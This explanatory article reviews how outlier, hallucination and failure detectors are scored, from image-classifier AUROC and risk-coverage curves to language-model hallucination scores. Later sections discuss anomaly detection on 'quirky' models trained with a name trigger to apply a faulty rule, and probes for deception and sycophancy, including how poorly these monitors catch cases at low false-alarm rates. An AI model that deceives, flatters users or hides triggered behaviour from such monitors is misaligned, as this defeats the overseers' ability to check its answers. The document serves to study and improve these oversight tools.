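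Softmax confidence and related scores make errors in both directions. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one correct label, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about them, although they are ID. With only these photographs as ID data, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD images was around 0.6. In the other direction, the scores did little better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, because the networks were as confident about these pictures as about ID images. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found zebras in that class, which weakens the example because zebra is an ImageNet class and a classifier should be confident about it.

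Several common remedies don't remove the mismatch:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure the classifier's uncertainty about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as the ID data grow, although the outliers remain just as foreign.
- An extra class for outliers helps only with similar ones. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its outlier class, detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
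- Larger networks learn more useful features, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still had an error of over 5% with the largest network tested.
- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by over 10%.

Li and colleagues also apply their argument to density models. In one example, ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model with the correct mean ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model whose mean is wrong and extremely negative ranks larger numbers as more anomalous, and its AUROC is 0.92. The worse model detects these outliers better only because they lie to the right of the ID data. If the outliers were centered on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.08.

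They conclude that researchers should develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But that probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which ID data alone can't provide, so a detector built without outliers has to use a substitute. How well a substitute works depends on the outliers in question, and label uncertainty has some value as one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, softmax confidence ranked an image from a new class as more outlying than an ID image about 80% of the time, even when the images differed very little in style.

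### Counting the classifier's errors

Many papers justify outlier detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that these papers then test something else. If the aim is to catch mistakes, they argue, the positives should be the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The choice of positives changes which images a detector ought to flag:

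| Test image | Different source? | New class? | Classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, classified correctly | No | No | No |
| Ordinary photograph, misclassified | No | No | Yes |
| Sketch of a known object, classified correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Sketch of a known object, misclassified | Yes | No | Yes |
| Photograph of an unknown object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an ordinary outlier test, a detector loses points for flagging a misclassified ID photograph, although the warning would have been useful. Let $e$ be the share of ID images that the classifier gets wrong. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC of the outliers against correctly classified ID images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC against misclassified ones, then

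$$\text{AUROC} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{right}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Suppose $e = 0.2$ and two detectors both have an $A_{\text{right}}$ of 0.85. If $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, their AUROCs are 0.79 and 0.81. The second detector scores higher only because it ranks the classifier's mistakes as more normal.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. With ImageNet-OOD as outliers, the largest logit had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence (80.5% versus 79.8%). When they also counted misclassified ID images as positives, softmax confidence had the higher AUROC (86.9% versus 84.1%). The two scores ranked the outliers almost identically, but the largest logit ranked misclassified ID images as more normal than softmax confidence did. Softmax confidence also had the highest AUROC of the nine scores in all five of their failure-detection tests.

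Comparing methods by their AUROC for failures can mislead, because some methods change the classifier and therefore which inputs count as failures. Suppose two systems each process ten inputs. System A makes one mistake, and its score ranks that input as the third most suspicious. System B makes three mistakes, which rank first, second and fourth. B has the higher AUROC, 0.95 to 0.78, even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

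Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). One accepts the least suspicious inputs first and calculates the error rate among the accepted inputs at each stage, then averages these error rates. Lower is better. System A's errors appear only once it accepts eight of the ten inputs, so its AURC is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac18 + \frac19 + \frac1{10}\right) \approx 0.034.$$

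System B's AURC is 0.079, so A does better on this measure. In a large comparison of methods from four research fields, plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

The AURC lacks some of the AUROC's advantages. It depends on how many outliers and other difficult inputs the test contains, so values from studies with different mixtures aren't directly comparable. It also averages over all levels of acceptance, including those at which the system rejects nearly everything. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower range, or a single level, may suit some applications better.

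As a compromise, they also propose removing misclassified ID images from tests on new classes. Whether the detector would flag those images then has no effect on its AUROC, and only $A_{\text{right}}$ remains in the formula above.

### Reducible error

Paplhám and colleagues separate mistakes that a better classifier would avoid from those that are unavoidable because the input is ambiguous. They define a classifier's regret on an input as its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor. Calculating regret requires the true probability of each label, which they approximate with datasets in which many people labeled the same image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

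Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog, while the classifier gives these labels probabilities of 90% and 10%. With the logarithmic loss, the classifier's expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.9 - 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.98.$$

The best prediction is 60% and 40%, with an expected loss of 0.67, so the regret is 0.31. If only the top label counts, the regret is zero, because both predictors choose "cat".

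The fourteen methods that Paplhám and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 ranked very differently by regret and by AUROC for outliers. The table adds the rank correlations for other datasets. DCIC is a group of image collections from fields such as microscopy. For each collection, the outliers are images from the other collections. APPA-REAL contains faces labeled with apparent ages. Its near outliers are drawn faces and the faces of dolls and animals, and its far outliers are general photographs.

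| ID data | Regret and near outliers | Regret and far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| DCIC (median, all outliers) | 0.21 | |

The regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so unstable training can't explain the low correlations on CIFAR-10H. The near-outlier and far-outlier rankings had a correlation of 0.92, similar to the 0.94 calculated earlier from OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 results. Consistent rankings across outlier sets therefore don't show that AUROC measures anything beyond how well the detectors separate those sets from the ID data.

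However, fourteen methods are too few to estimate correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.65, so the apparent difference between CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL could be due to chance. The correlations on CIFAR-10H also varied with the choice of loss, and were between 0.22 and 0.53 with two other losses.

A simple constructed example shows why the rankings can differ even when every quantity is known exactly. Paplhám and colleagues fit a curve to data with three unusual regions. The best score for regret flags the region where the true curve oscillates too quickly for the model to follow, the best score for outliers flags the region with few training points, and the best score for total error flags the region with very noisy measurements.

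These goals are not always so distinct on real data. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of methods by regret and by total error had a correlation of 0.96, so the methods that were good at avoiding errors in general, as Jaeger and colleagues want, were also good at identifying the reducible ones.

### Detecting the unfamiliar for its own sake

Detecting outliers can be useful even if they cause no errors. Jaeger and colleagues accept outlier labels for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier to make errors. For example, a factory that checks its products for scratches only needs to find the scratches. Yang and colleagues defend detecting new classes for systems that continue to learn, since images of unknown objects are worth collecting and labeling. A spacecraft's operator would also want to know about a failing sensor, even if the craft landed safely.

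The same reasoning can apply when there is a classifier. Suppose a hospital has measured its diagnostic model's error rate on images from its own scanner. That rate may not hold for images from a new scanner, so the hospital might want a warning when they arrive, before any mistakes come to light. In a test of failure detection, each warning would count as a false alarm if the model's diagnosis was correct.

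Li and colleagues point out that many users would prefer a model that works on images from a new scanner to a detector that flags them all. Training a model to ignore differences between scanners also tends to remove the information a detector needs to pick them up. A hospital that wants early warning of a new scanner should label every image from it as an outlier when testing detectors. If the hospital only wants to catch wrong diagnoses, it should label as outliers only the images the model gets wrong, and it may then choose a different detector.

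## What happens when language-model detectors are compared this way?

A detection test for language models might count false answers, unusual internal activity or deceptive replies as positives. Hallucination scores and anomaly detectors fitted to a model's activations use no examples of what they should detect. But supervised probes for deception are trained on constructed examples that stand in for real deception.

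### Hallucination scores

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent but false answer. AUROC is the primary measure in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting hallucinations. Many such methods use only the model's uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed one of the best-known scores, which takes three steps to compute:

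1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Use a second model to check which answers imply each other, and group those that do. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong together.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

If $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$ for question $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x).$$

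The score is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, 0.80 if they fall into three groups with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 2.30 if they fall into ten equally likely groups. Computing it requires no labeled hallucinations.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which are false answers that the model produces arbitrarily. If a model repeats the same mistake every time, its answers have zero entropy. If a benchmark counts both arbitrary and repeated errors as positives, the AUROC depends on their proportions.

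The advantage of semantic entropy also varies with the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares it with the negative log-likelihood of the answer, which takes much less computation to calculate. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy reached 0.884 on trivia and negative log-likelihood 0.664, but on medical questions the two were nearly equal, at 0.688 and 0.690. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) finds similar variation among scores computed from a model's internals. The scores that worked best on mathematics were not the best on history or counting.

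### How answers get their labels

To decide whether an answer is false, most benchmarks automatically compare it with a short reference answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that sequence, and recall is the share of the reference's words. Researchers often label an answer as a hallucination if their F1 score is below 0.3.

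This rule penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29 and the rule labels it a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how much such labels matter. It computes six scores for each answer, then labels the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini, a language model used as a judge. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral 7B's answers to questions people had typed into Google. Perplexity measures how unlikely the answer's words were on average, and eRank, Eigenscore and LogDet use the model's internal activations.

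| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Changing the labels moves semantic entropy from fourth place to first and perplexity from third to fifth. The paper gives the fall in perplexity's AUROC as 45.9%, but this is a percentage of the lower value. The judge's labels don't always lower AUROC. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

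The judge's labels also agreed much better than ROUGE-L's with those of three human annotators on 200 answers. However, the sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so it doesn't show how often either is wrong on ordinary answers.

### Random errors and shared errors

Wrong labels don't necessarily change the ranking of detectors. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish labeling errors unrelated to a detector's score from errors correlated with it.

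Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labeled as hallucinations are really correct, and a share $b$ of those labeled correct are really hallucinations. If the errors are unrelated to the score, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ has an expected measured value of

$$\frac12 + (1-a-b)\left(A - \frac12\right).$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.74 and 0.68. Both values move towards 0.5, so the estimate that Santilli and colleagues call unbiased in this case is unbiased only in the sense that it favours no detector.

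Shared errors are more serious because they can make a useless score look good. Suppose half of all answers are long, half are false, and length is unrelated to truth. Ranking answers by length then has a true AUROC of 0.5. But if the labeling rule marks every false answer and every long correct answer as a hallucination, two-thirds of the labeled hallucinations are long and all the answers labeled correct are short. The measured AUROC is $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = 0.83$.

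Many uncertainty scores depend on length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it falls with every token added. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53. A detector that flags improbable answers therefore tends to flag the same long answers that ROUGE-L mislabels.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight scores under seven labeling rules, using four models and four sets of questions. The ranking of the scores changed with the labeling rule. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but it ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges. The judges' labels also matched human labels most closely on 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using judges. They warn that a judge and a detector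 could share errors if both use the same model.

Other studies confirm that labels affect rankings. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers could improve a chosen method's ranking by picking a labeling rule that favours it. In *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which compares two scores, KLE and DSE, on trivia questions, DSE ranks higher with labels for sequences (0.757 to 0.664), but KLE ranks higher with labels for responses (0.741 to 0.653).

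### What the judge is asked

Even when a language model is the judge, someone still has to define what counts as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. If the reference is just "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second.

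Seven judges were compared against hand labels of factual correctness for 900 answers. GPT-5.4 was one of the most capable, but with a prompt about faithfulness it labeled 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral 7B as hallucinations. With a prompt about factual correctness, it mislabeled 40 of those correct answers and missed 17 of the 153 real hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 made 46 errors on the same 300 answers with the first prompt and 44 with the second, so the effect of the prompt's wording depends heavily on the judge.

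Valjakka and colleagues didn't measure how this affects the AUROC of hallucination detectors. It could well matter, because the answers mislabeled under the faithfulness prompt tend to contain extra detail, which makes them longer. Removing the extra detail from a set of answers reduced the share of correct answers that the judge mislabeled from 52.9% to 23.2%. A judge with the wrong prompt can therefore have the same bias against long answers as ROUGE-L.

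### Length as a real signal

Length is still useful with better labels, because false answers often really are longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when the judge labelled the answers and the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers from Mistral 7B had a mean AUROC of 0.713 over three sets of questions, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about pictures, length alone was better than semantic entropy at detecting one type of uncertain question (0.87 to 0.77 for one model).

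Comparing answers of similar length can remove this effect. In *U-Space* (2026), such a correction lowered the AUROC of length alone from 0.686 to 0.524, while the paper's own method lost only 1.8 percentage points. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches false and correct answers by length before testing any detector, which lowers the AUROC of length to between 0.50 and 0.53.

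A score may not rely on length even when longer responses are more often false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of responses to 85% among the longest, but finds that the uncertainty scores didn't consistently depend on length.

Whether to correct for length depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who only wants to catch false answers can reasonably use length as a clue. But the uncorrected AUROC isn't enough evidence that a score measures uncertainty about meaning, and a score that relies on length may stop working when users ask for brief answers.

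### Anomaly detectors fitted to activations

A model may also reach an acceptable-looking answer in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Engineers fit a detector to activations from trusted inputs, on which they know the model behaves normally, and then flag inputs with unusual activations. The image detectors described earlier work the same way.

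Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection on models with a known anomaly. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts.

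The trusted inputs were easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new names, both Alice-like and Bob-like, and the Bob-like prompts were the positives. Most detectors used scores such as the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around an input with the density around its neighbours.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC across tasks of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, and the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 and 0.762. The results differed greatly between tasks. The table gives the mean and the highest AUROC among detectors that had no access to the test data.

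| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The means for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because the Mistral experiments included two weak methods of a different kind, including a probe trained on labeled misconceptions. Researchers also learn which detector is best for each task only after the test.

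Some of the low values come from the models or tasks rather than the detectors. Llama never learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. On the population task, the right answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even the normal test inputs differed from the trusted ones. Sentiment is a clearer failure of the detectors, because the models did learn to behave differently on that task and the average detector was still close to chance. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from the research group behind the study, calls the Llama results discouraging and concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalies that these methods wouldn't reliably detect.

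High values can mislead too. Mistral didn't learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.878 on that task. The model's behaviour hardly differed, so they must have responded to some other difference between the prompts. This is possible because the labels depend only on which kind of name is in the prompt, not on what the model does with it. Bob's rule often gives the same answer as Alice's. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 for questions on which the two rules agreed and 0.790 for those on which they disagreed, so it did no better where the faulty rule changed the answer.

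An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and EleutherAI's *mad research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on it. A detector could do well just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice, a shortcut like those in image benchmarks. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis distance did no better on any Mistral task except modular addition, and it did much worse on many.

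The choice of detector often mattered less than the choice of task. Across tasks and network layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Another detector, quantum entropy, uses unlabeled test inputs as well as trusted ones and averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral. Its lead over the Mahalanobis distance reflects this extra data as well as a different formula.

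### Probes trained on constructed deception

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on labeled activations. A deception probe's training data include texts that researchers constructed to be deceptive, which leaves open how well the probe detects deception constructed in other ways.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest computes the mean activation of the deceptive examples, $\mu^+$, and of the honest ones, $\mu^-$, and scores an activation $h$ by

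$$s(h) = (\mu^+ - \mu^-)^\top h.$$

The others use logistic regression. The probes also differ in whether they read the last token, average over all relevant tokens, or learn which tokens to emphasise (the "attention" probe).

The training data for deception consist of 306 true facts, each presented once with an instruction to be honest and once with one to be deceptive. The probe reads only the unfinished statement of the fact, which is identical in both versions. Bajwa and Poesio tested the probes on held-out facts and on two other datasets that they call out-of-distribution, meaning that both the honest and the deceptive examples come from a new source.

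In the first, AI Liar, the assistant's answer is again identical in each pair, and only the situation described before it determines whether it is honest or deceptive. In the second, Roleplaying, a character has a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers are different texts. The table shows the AUROCs, with 95% bootstrap intervals for the new datasets.

| Probe | Held-out facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Roleplaying, TPR at 1% FPR |
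|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 (0.90–0.99) | 0.669 (0.63–0.71) | 1.1% |
| Difference of means, average | 1.000 | 0.992 (0.97–1.00) | 0.654 (0.61–0.69) | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 (0.70–0.93) | 0.554 (0.51–0.60) | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 | 0.974 (0.93–1.00) | 0.706 (0.67–0.74) | 7.8% |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 | 0.989 (0.97–1.00) | 0.657 (0.62–0.69) | 4.9% |

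Sampling error can't explain the drop from AI Liar to Roleplaying, because the intervals for the two datasets don't overlap for any probe. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar is easier because it defines deception the same way as the training data. If so, a high AUROC on a new dataset shows only that a probe works in new situations, and the probe may still fail when deception is defined differently.

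The held-out facts were also little help in choosing a probe. Three probes had a perfect AUROC on them but differed by up to 5 percentage points on Roleplaying. Of the two last-token probes, logistic regression did better on the held-out facts and much worse on Roleplaying.

At a 1% FPR on Roleplaying, three of the probes caught between 1.1% and 1.6% of the deceptive answers, while random scores would catch 1%. Bajwa and Poesio don't report this for the other two test sets because each has fewer than 100 honest examples. AI Liar has 27, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 3.7%. The very high AUROCs for deception therefore come from the tests too small to show whether the probes would work at a low false-alarm rate.

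Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for two other behaviours, with larger test sets. One kind detects high-stakes situations and was trained on synthetic requests. Its new dataset contains real conversations. The other detects sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. It was trained on topics such as cities and translations, and its new dataset is about arithmetic. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the TPR at a 1% FPR.

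| Probe | High stakes, held-out | High stakes, new | Sycophancy, held-out | Sycophancy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.885 / 31% | 0.687 / 2.5% | 0.976 / 86% | 0.879 / 20.0% |
| Difference of means, average | 0.962 / 40% | 0.737 / 2.3% | 0.928 / 60% | 0.802 / 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 / 68% | 0.686 / 5.5% | 0.975 / 86% | 0.847 / 5.2% |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.993 / 86% | 0.774 / 5.1% | 0.970 / 79% | 0.825 / 4.6% |
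| Logistic regression, attention | 0.996 / 94% | 0.755 / 7.3% | 0.974 / 87% | 0.861 / 5.0% |

The attention probe caught 94% of held-out high-stakes requests at a 1% FPR but only 7.3% of high-stakes conversations in the new dataset. On the arithmetic questions, the AUROCs of the two best sycophancy probes differed by less than 2 percentage points, yet one caught four times as many sycophantic replies as the other. Even these rates depend on setting the threshold with negatives from the new data.

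The sycophancy probes may have learned only to detect agreement with the user. All the sycophantic replies agree with the user, but so do 29% of the other replies in the training data, because the user was right. A detector that detects only agreement would have an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855$ and a TPR of about 3.4% at a 1% FPR. If the arithmetic questions have the same proportions, four of the five probes did about as well on them as such a detector, or worse. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this shortcut.

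Bajwa and Poesio attribute much of the gap between their results and earlier ones to model size. Their best probe scored an AUROC of 0.706 on Roleplaying, where researchers at Apollo Research had reported 0.964 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Size may contribute, but Bajwa and Poesio also cite an earlier result in which the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference of about 0.03 is far smaller than the gap of about 0.26 on Roleplaying, so other differences, such as the training data or how the probe was built, may matter more.

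The results don't show whether the drop on new data comes from unfamiliar deception or from unfamiliar honest text, because both classes change at once. One could separate the two by testing new deceptive examples against old honest ones, and old deceptive examples against new honest ones, though the probes might then distinguish the classes by style instead of deception. All three deception datasets also use a system prompt to elicit deception by giving the model an instruction, a situation or a role. The AUROCs therefore aren't direct evidence of how well the probes would detect deception that arises without such a prompt.
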